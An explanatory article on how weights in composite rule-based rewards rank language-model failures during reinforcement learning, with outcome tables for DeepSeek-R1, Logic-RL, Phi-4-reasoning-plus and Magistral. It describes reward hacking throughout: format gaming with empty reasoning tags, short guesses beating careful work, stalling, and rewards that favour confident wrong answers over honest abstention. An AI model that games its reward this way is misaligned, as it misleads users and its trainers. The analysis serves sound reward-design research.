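# How the weights in a composite rule-based reward rank a model's failures

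## What a composite rule-based reward is

A composite rule-based reward is a single number that a program assigns to a language model's response during training. The program runs several fixed checks on the response, multiplies each check's score by a weight, and adds the results. One check might compare the final answer with a reference answer, while others look for a required layout or count the words. Developers use such rewards to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The weights determine which of two flawed responses gets the higher reward, and training then makes that kind of response more common.

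### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust its behaviour through post-training, which *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on the subject, divides into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses. In preference tuning, a scorer learned from people's preferences rates the model's responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an ordinary program scores them, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. The name of this third method comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open language model, whose developers replaced the learned reward model in the existing preference-training setup with a checking function. The function gave a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise.

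In each step of this training, the training program picks a prompt, such as a maths problem whose answer is on file. The model writes several responses, called rollouts, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random. A verifier then extracts the final answer from each rollout and checks whether it is correct. In the usual arrangement, which *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) sets out, the verifier compares the output with a reference and returns one number. The training algorithm compares each rollout's number with the average for that prompt, and changes the model's parameters to make rollouts above the average more likely and rollouts below it less likely.

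In this process, that one number is the only feedback the model gets on a response. It never receives a worked solution or any comment on where the response went wrong.

### Components and weights

Developers usually care about more than correctness, so most recipes score several properties separately. Each score is a component of the reward.

A correctness component rewards a response when the verifier matches the final answer, or when a program the model has written passes its tests. A format component rewards layout, such as putting the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. Completeness components measure how much of a task the response accomplishes. The task score in *PRIME* (2026), a training method for algorithmic reasoning, can give partial credit for correct intermediate states. A length component usually favours short responses. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li,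 Woo and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward of 1 to any response under 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 0 to anything longer. A language component discourages the model from switching between languages in its reasoning.

The standard way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the component scores for one response, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and R is the total. According to *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used Hugging Face training library, the software adds the outputs of the user's scoring functions, or takes their weighted sum if the user also supplies weights. Developers choose very different numbers. *PRIME* multiplies task completion by 10 and format by 0.1, whereas *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) reports a maths reward with 2.0 for the right answer and up to 1.7 for everything else.

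A weight means little without the range of the score it multiplies. A component scored from 0 to 2 with a weight of 1 counts as much as one scored from 0 to 1 with a weight of 2. Readers of a published recipe therefore need both figures, but recipes do not always give both.

### DeepSeek-R1's reward

The best-known example is also one of the simplest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. Each training step covered 32 questions, and the model produced 16 responses to each question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses over 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

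The reward behind this had two components. The accuracy component checked maths answers against a reference and ran code against test cases. The format component paid the model for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags. DeepSeek added the two with the same weight:

R = accuracy + format

The company kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model comes to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. Fixed checks are harder to exploit than learned reward models, but the designers must still choose how much each check counts relative to the others. Equal weights are one such choice, even if nobody thought hard about them.

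Suppose both components are scored 0 or 1. A correct answer without the reasoning tags then earns 1 + 0 = 1, and a wrong answer with perfect tags earns 0 + 1 = 1, so the reward ranks them equally. DeepSeek's paper scores maths accuracy as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise but gives no scale for format, so scoring format 0 or 1 is an assumption. It is a natural one because the sample format check in Hugging Face's documentation, modelled on DeepSeek's, returns 1.0 or 0.0.

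DeepSeek's verifier can find the final answer only if it is in a specified place, such as inside a box. The tie therefore concerns a response that boxes the right answer but leaves out the reasoning tags. A response that states the right answer in the middle of a sentence, with no box, may earn nothing. Hugging Face's documentation tests its sample format check on two short arithmetic responses, both right. The one with tags scores 1 and the one without scores 0. Neither puts its answer in a box, so the sample accuracy check a few lines later, which looks only inside a box, would count both as wrong.

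For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a language component directly to the total reward. This component is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. In a test on a smaller model, it kept the language of the reasoning stable, left maths performance about the same and slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding performance because people found the output easier to read.

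### From the total to the update

DeepSeek trained with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. It turns totals into updates by comparing the rollouts for one prompt with each other. If the rollouts have totals R₁ to R_G, the group-relative advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the totals spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. (The full algorithm also limits how far the model can move in one update.) Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects of its own on how strongly each prompt counts.

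Take one prompt and four rollouts, scored with the equal-weight reward above. The mean total is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71.

| Rollout | Accuracy | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Correct, without tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, with tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, without tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The responses in the two middle rows have equal totals. One solved the problem and the other did not, but the algorithm treats them identically because it computes the advantage from the total, without the component scores. The same is true of any two responses to the same prompt with equal totals. Li and colleagues describe the combined reward as "the one scalar the optimizer sees". In the basic form of GRPO, every token of a rollout also receives the same advantage, so the update does not distinguish the tags from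 the algebra.

If the last rollout is replaced with a second one that is correct and has its tags, the totals become 2, 1, 1 and 2, the mean rises to 1.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The correct answer without tags now has a negative advantage, and training discourages it exactly as much as the wrong answer with tags. *GDEPO* (2026) derives the general result that when a reward mixes correctness with other components, those components can give a correct response a negative advantage.

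Under GRPO, a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other responses to the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses. A response with a positive total can therefore be discouraged, one with a negative total can be encouraged, and adding 5 points to every total would change nothing. If all the totals in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, so a group of four wrong answers in perfect tags teaches the model nothing about that prompt. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes this zero advantage for groups scored by a single pass-or-fail verifier, and it also applies to composite totals.

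Training can favor one way of answering over another even when a response of each kind receives the same reward. Li and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21, which is 4. When they had trained the model on correctness alone, it worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got it right. When they had trained it on correctness plus the 200-token brevity score, with equal weight, it answered 1 in 8 tokens. Both responses total 1 on the summed reward, the first for being correct and the second for being short. But a short guess gets its point every time, while a long solution gets its point only when the reasoning succeeds, so guessing has the higher average reward. Both checks worked as designed, and the problem came from weighting them equally.

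### Abstention, hedging and format gaming

Three other kinds of response make weights harder to set than wrong answers and missing tags do. Suppose a model is asked what year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. The answer is 1494.

An abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know." Many rewards don't score it separately. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier that gives a positive reward for a correct answer and a negative one in "other situations", so an honest abstention scores the same as a confident error. The equal-weight reward also scores the two equally. Suppose four rollouts all have proper tags, and one is an abstention, two are wrong guesses and one is a lucky guess of the correct answer, 1494. Their totals are 1, 1, 1 and 2. The lucky guess has an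 advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each, so the update discourages "I don't know" as much as it discourages a wrong date.

Hedging means stating low confidence, being vague or naming several candidate answers, as in "Probably 1492 or 1494, though I'm not certain." The reward for a hedged answer depends on how the verifier matches text, which a table of weights doesn't show. If the correct answer is 1494, this response gets no reward from a verifier that requires an exact match, but full reward from one that searches the whole response for "1494". The second verifier would also give full reward to a list of every year in the fifteenth century.

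Format gaming is earning the format score without doing what the format was meant to ensure. For example, a response might put only "Let me think about this step by step" between the reasoning tags and then give 1500 as its answer. It earns the format score because its tags are in order. Hugging Face's sample check would accept even empty reasoning tags. If the answer were right, such a response would earn the maximum reward.

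Most designers would consider some of these failures worse than others. Someone who wants an honest model would presumably rank a correct answer with missing tags highest, "I don't know" some way below it, and an invented date preceded by apparent reasoning lowest. With equal weights and 0-or-1 scores, all three receive a reward of 1 if the abstention and the invented date carry their tags. Different weights would separate some of them, but could just as easily rank them in the wrong order as in the right one. Evaluating any composite reward therefore means checking how its weights rank the model's failures and whether anyone would deliberately choose that ranking.

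## Listing every outcome and reading the order the weights give

An outcome table shows how a reward ranks failures by listing every kind of response the model could give and the reward each one earns. Making one takes a few minutes and no training run. Published recipes often rank a pair of responses in an order that nobody would have chosen.

### Building the table

A response can contain a correct answer, a wrong answer, an abstention, or unparseable text, in which the verifier finds nothing to compare with the reference. It can also be cut off at the length limit. Each of these five outcomes can come in good or bad format, which makes ten rows. Some rows are nearly empty in practice. For instance, a cut-off response rarely has good format because it usually lacks its closing tag.

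The procedure is:

1. Write the rows in the order the designer wants, best first.
2. Trace each row through the scoring rules and note the score from every component. Look for rules that replace the sum with a fixed value.
3. Multiply the scores by their weights and add them up.
4. Sort the rows by total.
5. Compare the two orders. Mark every inversion, which is a pair that the reward ranks opposite to what the designer wants, and every tie between outcomes that the designer would separate.

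A post on the forum LessWrong, *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument*, has a reward simple enough to practise on. Its author trained a model on format alone and then on accuracy alone, saw that the model learned format much better, and so gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 and format 0.3 in the combined reward. If both components score 0 or 1, the table looks like this:

| Outcome | Accuracy × 0.7 | Format × 0.3 | Total |
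|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Correct, bad format | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, good format | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Abstained, good format | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unparseable, good format | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong, abstained or unparseable, bad format | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correct answer in bad format now scores well above a well-formatted wrong one, whereas equal weights would have tied them. But "I don't know" still ties with a wrong answer in the same format, and a badly formatted "I don't know" ranks below a well-formatted made-up answer. No choice of weights can break the tie between "I don't know" and a wrong answer, because neither component scores abstaining differently from answering wrongly.

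The score for a cut-off response depends on the verifier. The extractor in the post was lenient, and a lenient enough one could find the right answer in unfinished reasoning, so the response would score 0.7. According to a copy of the documentation hosted by Mintlify, an accuracy function in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, gives 0.0 to a response that has the right answer in a box but never ends its reasoning. The same function returns no score when the reference answer can't be parsed, so the table needs a row for that case too.

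Few papers state the order in which their reward should rank failures. *PRISM* (2026), a method that recovers a language model's instructions from its internal activations, is an exception. Its reward gives a weight of 1.0 to the share of instructions recovered and −0.4 to invented ones, because an auditor can see an invented instruction but not a missed covert one. A length penalty subtracts 0.15 for each item by which a report falls short of half the true number of instructions.

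Even here, a table reveals a ranking that the stated reasons don't cover. Suppose the model has six instructions. An empty report recovers nothing and invents nothing, but it is three items short of half, so it earns −0.45. A report of six inventions has an acceptable length and earns −0.4. The invented report therefore scores higher, assuming that the hallucination score is the share of invented items and that the length penalty applies to empty reports. With five instructions, the empty report scores higher by 0.025.

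### Ranges and the dominance condition

A component can change the total by at most its weight multiplied by the distance between its highest and lowest scores. This product, the weighted range, is the number to compare across components. In *MAGE* (2026), a training method for agents that play games and complete tasks, success earns +10 and failure −10, a range of 20, while an invalid action subtracts only 0.5, so avoiding invalid actions can't plausibly make up for losing. The effect of a weight is easier to misjudge when the score is unbounded. A penalty of just 0.001 per token puts 4.5 points between a 500-token response and a 5,000-token one. *What Broke & Why* similarly warns that a component with large variance can dominate a sum even at a small weight.

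Most designers want every correct answer to beat every wrong one. The condition for this comes from comparing the two extreme cases. Let correctness have weight w, with score a for a right answer and b for a wrong one. Let each other component k have a positive weight wₖ, a lowest score lₖ and a highest score hₖ. Then:

worst correct response = w·a + Σ wₖlₖ

best wrong response = w·b + Σ wₖhₖ

The first is larger than the second exactly when

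w(a − b) > Σ wₖ(hₖ − lₖ)

The weighted gap between the correctness scores of right and wrong answers must exceed the sum of the weighted ranges of all the other components. If correctness has more than two levels, a is the lowest score a right answer can get and b is the highest a wrong answer can get. When accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1, the condition fails with equal weights, because it becomes 1 > 1, but holds with weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format.

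Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe the two-component case in *Mental-R1*. Their model classifies written statements for signs of depression, stress and similar conditions. It earns +0.5 or −0.5 for format and +η or −η for the answer. They state that correct answers outrank format compliance only if the answer weight is larger than the format weight, which here means 2η > 1.

But Wang and colleagues vary η, making it larger for rare labels and small datasets. Judging by the sizes of their eight datasets, a label of average rarity in the largest one gets an η of roughly 0.39. At that value, a wrong answer in good tags (+0.11) scores higher than a right answer in broken tags (−0.11). They intend some of this, since they want correctness to count most for rare classes early in training. They also point out that η stops mattering once all the rollouts for a prompt have the right format,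 because it then scales every reward in the group equally.

The condition assumes that the worst scores can all occur in one response, which makes it slightly too strict when components depend on each other. Jamwal and Bhat (2026) give an example in *Structured Q&A Reasoning for Language Models*, a Stanford course report. Their model, which reasons in pairs of questions and answers, earns 1 for a correct result and 0.1 for format, and can lose up to 0.1 for length and 0.1 for faulty structure. A language model also scores the reasoning from −1 to 1, with weight λ. Summing the ranges gives 0.3 + 2λ < 1, so λ must stay below 0.35. Jamwal and Bhat arrive at 0.4 because they assume that the worst correct response still earns its format reward. That is reasonable in their setup because the judge gives 0 to a response without valid pairs, so a correct response that loses the format reward for that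 reason can't also lose λ.

The paper's experiments tested λ at 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, and no reward hacking was seen. All four values lie inside the paper's bound, so the experiments don't show what harm crossing it would have caused.

A reward can also fail the condition and still rank real responses correctly. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) studied rewards built from rubrics, which are lists of criteria, and counted a group of responses as correctly ranked only if every required pair was in order. Unequal scales among the criteria could help or hurt a pair's ordering, and misrankings were concentrated where the imbalance worked against the underlying signal. A reward that fails the condition therefore needs to be checked on the particular pairs that matter.

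A reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still teach the wrong behaviour, because short guesses can have the higher average reward, as they did in the remainder example. With a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, any correct answer beats any wrong one. But on a problem that careful working solves 30% of the time, long responses average 0.3 while short guesses earn at least 0.5. Li and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of training, the brevity weight must stay below the correctness weight multiplied by the success rate of careful work to prevent this. On a prompt that the model almost never solves, that limit is close to 0, so no single brevity weight is safe for a whole dataset. In their experiments, lowering the weight delayed the model's switch to optimising the secondary score but didn't prevent it.

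Raising the weight on a quality doesn't reliably improve that quality. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write process models (formal descriptions of workflows) and scored them on three qualities. With equal weights, the syntax score was 0.926. When syntax received 60% of the weight, the score fell to 0.662 because the model collapsed into a narrow set of outputs that mostly broke the syntax rules. An outcome table shows which outcomes a reward favours, but not whether training will reach them.

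### Logic-RL

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about an island where the model has to work out who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. The model's average accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.89, and other researchers reused the reward. A response earns +1 if its format is correct and −1 if it isn't. Its answer earns +2 if it matches the reference, −1.5 if it is wrong, and −2 if it is missing or can't be parsed.

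| Outcome | Format | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, valid tags | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Wrong, valid tags | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know", valid tags | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Cut off before the answer | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Wrong, broken tags | −1 | −2, unchecked | −3 |
| Correct, broken tags | −1 | −2, unchecked | −3 |

When the tags are valid, a wrong answer scores −0.5 and "I don't know" scores −1. A guess with probability p of being right earns 3p − 0.5(1 − p), or 3.5p − 0.5, on average. This is above −1 even when p is zero, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. In a three-person puzzle, random labels are right one time in eight and average about −0.06, nearly a full point more than an honest "I don't know".

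The totals in the last two rows have to be inferred. Xie and colleagues write that they check the answer once the format is valid, but their formulas don't give the total when it isn't. If the program scored the two parts independently, a correct answer in broken tags would earn −1 + 2 = +1, more than any wrong answer. If it skips the answer check and assigns −2 for the answer, the same response earns −3. The second reading looks right. *C²GSPG* (2025), which reuses the reward, lists the possible totals as −3, −1, −0.5 and 3, which excludes +1. Similar scoring code that a third party posted on Hugging Face also assigns −2 for the answer whenever the format check fails.

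Logic-RL's published numbers meet the dominance condition, since the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 3.5 and the range of the format reward is 2. Skipping the answer check when the tags are broken undoes this, because a right answer in broken tags then scores 2.5 points below a wrong answer in good ones. This is why step 2 of the procedure includes looking for rules that bypass the sum.

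Projects that reuse this reward also disagree about what the −2 is for. *C²GSPG* and *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) describe −1.5 as the score for a partially correct answer and −2 as the score for a completely wrong one. Under that scheme, a completely wrong guess would tie with "I don't know" and a partly right one would still beat it. In the Hugging Face adaptation, any text between the answer tags that differs from the reference gets −1.5, so "I don't know" would tie with every wrong answer. Abstaining never scores higher than guessing in any of the three versions, but the gap depends on a few lines of parsing code.

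### Phi-4-reasoning-plus

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a 14-billion-parameter model that had a short round of reinforcement learning on maths problems. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, give its reward in full. The main component combines correctness with length L, in tokens. For a correct answer the score is 1.0 up to 25,600 tokens and then falls along a cosine curve to 0.5 at the 31,744-token limit. For a wrong answer, it starts at −1.0 and rises with length:

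score = −0.5 − 0.25 × (1 + cos(πL / 3,702)), for L up to 3,702

From 3,702 tokens on, it stays at −0.5. Two overrides replace this score: −0.5 for a response that never reaches its end marker, and −1.0 for missing or misused thinking tags. The result has a weight of 8/13, and a penalty for repeated phrases has a weight of 1/13. With no repetition, the totals are:

| Outcome | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|
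| Correct, up to 25,600 tokens | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Correct, at the length limit | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Wrong, 3,702 tokens or more | −0.5 | −0.31 |
| "I don't know", 3,702 tokens or more | −0.5 | −0.31 |
| Unfinished | −0.5 | −0.31 |
| Wrong, 1,851 tokens | −0.75 | −0.46 |
| Wrong, 370 tokens | −0.99 | −0.61 |
| "I don't know", 370 tokens | −0.99 | −0.61 |
| Broken thinking tags, right or wrong | −1.0 | −0.62 |

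The abstention rows assume that the verifier treats "I don't know" as an incorrect answer, since the reward has no other category for it. At 370 tokens, L / 3,702 is about 0.1, the cosine is 0.951, and the score is −0.5 − 0.25 × 1.951, or about −0.99. So a model that quickly abstains on a problem it can't solve gets almost the lowest reward available. It would get a higher reward for a wrong answer after 3,702 tokens. Even in a long response, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected reward.

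Among complete responses with intact tags, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. The worst correct answer scores 0.5 and the best wrong answer −0.5, a gap of 0.62 after weighting. The repetition penalty subtracts only about 0.08, even when a single five-word phrase fills the whole response. The override again inverts the order by ranking a correct answer with a faulty thinking tag below every wrong answer with intact tags. A correct answer without a box can still earn the full score, because the program passes responses without a box to a language model that acts as verifier.

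The row for a response that runs out of tokens in the middle of its reasoning is ambiguous, because two overrides apply, −0.5 for a missing end marker and −1.0 for a missing closing thinking tag. Abdin and colleagues don't specify which takes precedence. The choice affects the ranking, since the response scores no worse than a considered wrong answer at −0.5 but gets the lowest possible score at −1.0.

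Abdin and colleagues also report that wrong answers grew longer faster than right ones during training. They attribute this to the reward, which is higher for longer thinking when the answer is wrong. They regard growing length as desirable because the model does more computation before it answers. Accuracy on the AIME maths competition rose by more than 10% within 90 training steps.

The reward can't fully explain the long wrong answers. A wrong answer's score rises with length only up to 3,702 tokens and then stays flat, yet Abdin and colleagues describe wrong responses that used the entire 31,000-token allowance. The formula penalizes length only in correct answers, which start to lose reward at 25,600 tokens. Hard problems also produce long responses and wrong ones, whatever the reward. And the training objective divides each response's contribution by its length, which weakens the penalty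 on each token of a long wrong response. A run without the length term would separate these causes, but Abdin and colleagues don't describe one.

### Magistral

*Magistral* (2025) describes Mistral's first reasoning model. The model's reward starts with a gate, a rule that sets the whole reward to a floor value unless a condition is met. The response must open with a thinking tag, contain exactly one pair of such tags and, for maths, put the final answer in a box. If the response fails any of these requirements, the reward is 0 and grading stops. A response that passes gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct and 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language. Responses close to the length limit lose up to 0.1.

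| Outcome | Format | Correctness | Language | Total before length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed, one language | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Correct, boxed, mixed languages | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, boxed, one language | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "I don't know", boxed, one language | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, boxed, mixed languages | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Correct, no box | 0 | ungraded | ungraded | 0 |
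| "I don't know", no box | 0 | ungraded | ungraded | 0 |
| Cut off before the answer | 0 | ungraded | ungraded | 0 |

The dominance condition holds among responses that pass the gate, because correctness is worth 0.9 and language and length together are worth only 0.2. It fails when a response that passes the gate is compared with one that doesn't, because a correct answer without a box earns 0, while a boxed wrong answer that meets the language and length criteria earns 0.2.

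How much this matters depends on the other rollouts. Suppose two rollouts are correct and boxed, one is wrong and boxed, and one is correct without a box. The totals are 1.1, 1.1, 0.2 and 0, with a mean of 0.6, so training discourages the last two. If instead three are wrong and boxed and one is correct without a box, the mean is 0.15, so training encourages the three wrong answers slightly and discourages the only correct one.

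There is a reasonable argument for giving correct unboxed answers a low total. The verifier can only check an answer it can find, and a model rewarded for using the box will soon use it nearly every time. After that, few correct answers are unboxed, so their low total does little harm. The same argument doesn't apply to abstentions. The model will keep getting questions it can't answer for as long as the dataset contains any, and on each of them a boxed guess with probability p of being right earns on average 0.9p more than a boxed "I don't know".

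In all three recipes, a well-formatted wrong answer scores higher than a badly formatted correct one. The gap is about 18% of the range between the highest and lowest totals in Magistral, 25% in Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and 42% in Logic-RL, if a format failure in Logic-RL totals −3. Logic-RL also scores an abstention below a wrong answer of the same length and format, while the other two score them equally.

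None of the three reward descriptions mentions abstention. The rows for "I don't know" are inferences from the formulas and from how a verifier would probably read those words, rather than choices the designers defended. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on training search agents, makes the general point that the standard binary reward "fundamentally fails to supervise the abstention action".

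### Rewards from 2026

Outsiders mostly can't make these tables for the largest recent models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the architecture and pretraining settings of a 1.6-trillion-parameter open-weight model in detail, but its account of the rewards gives no weights or penalty sizes. It says only that simple rule-based verifiers or test cases work for tasks that are easy to check, and that length penalties differed across the model's three levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models with their own reward signals before distilling them into the final model, so a single table wouldn't cover the training even if the weights were published. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rewards contain the inversions found in the 2025 recipes.

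Smaller projects publish more, and some of the same patterns appear in their work. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) works through a reward for a problem whose answer is 117. A boxed 117 earns 1.0, and a boxed 118, a known near miss, earns 0.6. Without a box, the program can't extract the answer, so the response earns only its score for reasoning steps, minus 0.5. If the reasoning score can't exceed 1, a correct solution without a box earns at most 0.5 and ranks below the boxed near miss.

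*VeriLogic* (2026) trains models on logic problems and scores correctness and format separately, each as 0 or 1. An unparseable answer gets the same 0 for correctness as a wrong one. One permitted answer is "Unknown", which means that the premises don't settle the question. If the premises do settle it, a model that answers "Unknown" because it is unsure has made a false claim, and the outcome table should list that response as wrong.

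Other 2026 rewards rank failures differently from the older ones. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports several training runs on a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model. In one, a response that scores no better than its group's average loses up to 0.25 once it passes 32,768 tokens. This penalty ranks long failures below short ones, the reverse of the order in Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

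In another run, the model uses tools, and its reward is the share of required criteria it meets. If it causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes 0.25c − 0.25. Assuming c is the share of criteria met, a complete job with one such side effect earns 0, the same as doing nothing, and half a job with one earns −0.125. An attempt to access the system behind the test environment earns −0.25.

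*MAGE* also ranks an episode without a clear result above a loss, giving 0 for the first and −10 for the second. An agent that is likely to lose more often than it wins would therefore score higher by stalling until the episode ends.

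## How training changes the weights, and when to use a gate

GRPO keeps the outcome table's ranking among the rollouts for one prompt, but it divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, which changes how strongly each difference counts. A format weight of 0.1 can have ten times as much influence on one prompt as on another, and on some prompts weights of 0.1 and 1.0 have the same effect. A large weight on correctness therefore doesn't guarantee that training puts correctness first, so some designers use a gate or a conditioned reward, which counts one component only when a more important one is satisfied.

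### When the written weight cancels

Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a prompt. Three are in valid format and earn 0.1 each, and one is in broken format and earns 0. The mean total is 0.075 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. Each valid response is 0.025 above the mean, which gives it an advantage of +0.58, while the broken one is 0.075 below the mean, which gives it an advantage of −1.73.

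If the designer raises the format weight to 1.0, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation both become ten times larger, so the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73. A weight of 0.001 would give the same result. Format is the only reward component that varies in this group, so it determines the whole update.

A component that is constant within the group has no effect on the advantages. Suppose all four responses have valid format and two are correct. Format adds the same amount to every total, so it cancels when the group mean is subtracted. The correct responses get an advantage of +1 and the incorrect ones get −1, whether the format weight is 0, 0.1 or 10. Once a model almost always uses the right format, the format weight has no effect on most prompts.

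Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a formula that covers both cases:

effective weight of component k = wₖ × σₖ / σ_total

Here wₖ is the written weight, σₖ is the standard deviation of the component's scores within the group, and σ_total is the standard deviation of the totals. In the group of four wrong answers, the effective weight of format is 0.1 × 0.433 / 0.0433, or 1.

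If one of the three valid responses is also correct, and correctness has a weight of 1, the totals become 1.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. σ_total rises to 0.449, and the effective weight of format drops to about 0.1. The advantage gap between a wrong answer in valid format and one in broken format shrinks from 2.31 to 0.22.

The formula also shows that changing one weight changes the effect of the others. If the designer raises the format weight to 1 in this mixed group, the effective weight of correctness falls from 0.96 to 0.61, although its written weight stays at 1. Girgis and colleagues study training in which a program adjusts the weights to reach target compliance rates. This side effect is a particular problem there because every adjustment to one penalty changes the effect of the others.

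Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The format weight then matters again in the group of four wrong answers:

| Format weight | With division: valid, broken | Without division: valid, broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.58, −1.73 | +0.025, −0.075 |
| 1.0 | +0.58, −1.73 | +0.25, −0.75 |

Whether the cancellation does harm depends on the component. A model can still learn to close its tags on prompts it can't solve. But a brevity score trains it to give up quickly on those prompts, which need the most work. This is another reason no single brevity weight is safe for a whole dataset, as Li and colleagues point out.

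They also tested an artificial component that rewarded negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of their problems. Every weight they tried from 0.1 to 0.5 led Qwen3-1.7B to answer almost every problem with a negative number. On the larger Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 did almost no harm. A weight that does little harm to one model may therefore be harmful to another.

### A test on agents

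*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested whether weights drop out when language models train as agents. The main test used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks with up to 50 steps. Success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step the model also predicted features of what it would see next, and it earned a bonus when its prediction score improved. The bonus had a weight of 0.1 and could shift an episode's total by at most 0.1, so it looked negligible next to the success reward of 10.

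In the final evaluation on 140 games, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 0.7% of them after training with the bonus and 42.9% after training without it. Early in training, all four attempts at a task often failed. In those groups, the bonus supplied most of the variation, and the division scaled it up. The model learned to make its surroundings predictable, which caused more failures and therefore more groups in which only the bonus varied. By the end of training, its predictions were perfect and it used all 50 steps.

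Wang then repeated the run with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in the failed groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend, and the final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%. These advantages are much larger than those in the four-response example because Wang's software normalised all the steps of four episodes together, and one unusual score can stand out far more among up to 200 scores than among four.

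The weight cancels only under certain conditions:

- One component must supply nearly all the variation. If format and length both vary among four wrong answers, multiplying both weights by ten changes nothing, but changing only one of them shifts the balance. Wang's reward included a penalty for invalid actions of about the same size as the bonus, so the cancellation depended on the bonus varying much more than the penalty.
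- The task scores must be nearly equal. A single success worth 10 makes a bonus of 0.1 small again. But the scores don't have to be identical. In a shopping environment with graded task scores, the same bonus reduced success from 60% to 0.5%.
- The standard deviation must be much larger than the small constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. Wang's software used 0.000001. In the example of four wrong answers, the format weight would have to fall to about 0.000002 before that constant made much difference.
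- The component must still vary. Once every rollout earns the same score, its contribution is zero.

Leaving out the division prevented the collapse. The model then solved 52.9% of the games with the bonus and 57.9% without it, so the bonus did little harm but brought no benefit. When the division was kept and groups in which every attempt failed were discarded, the model solved 40.7%, close to the 42.9% baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also prevented the collapse, though this was tested in only one run. Switching off the division after the collapse didn't reverse it.

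Most of Wang's comparisons rest on one run each, and all the main ones use Qwen3 models, so small gaps such as 40.7% versus 42.9% are uncertain. The fall to almost zero is much better established, since it recurred in eleven runs across three model sizes.

### Normalising each component separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose another solution. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, computes a separate advantage for each component and applies the weights afterwards:

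A = w₁(r₁ − mean₁)/std₁ + … + wₙ(rₙ − meanₙ)/stdₙ

A final step rescales the results across the whole batch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the TRL library offers this order of operations as the setting "normalize_then_sum".

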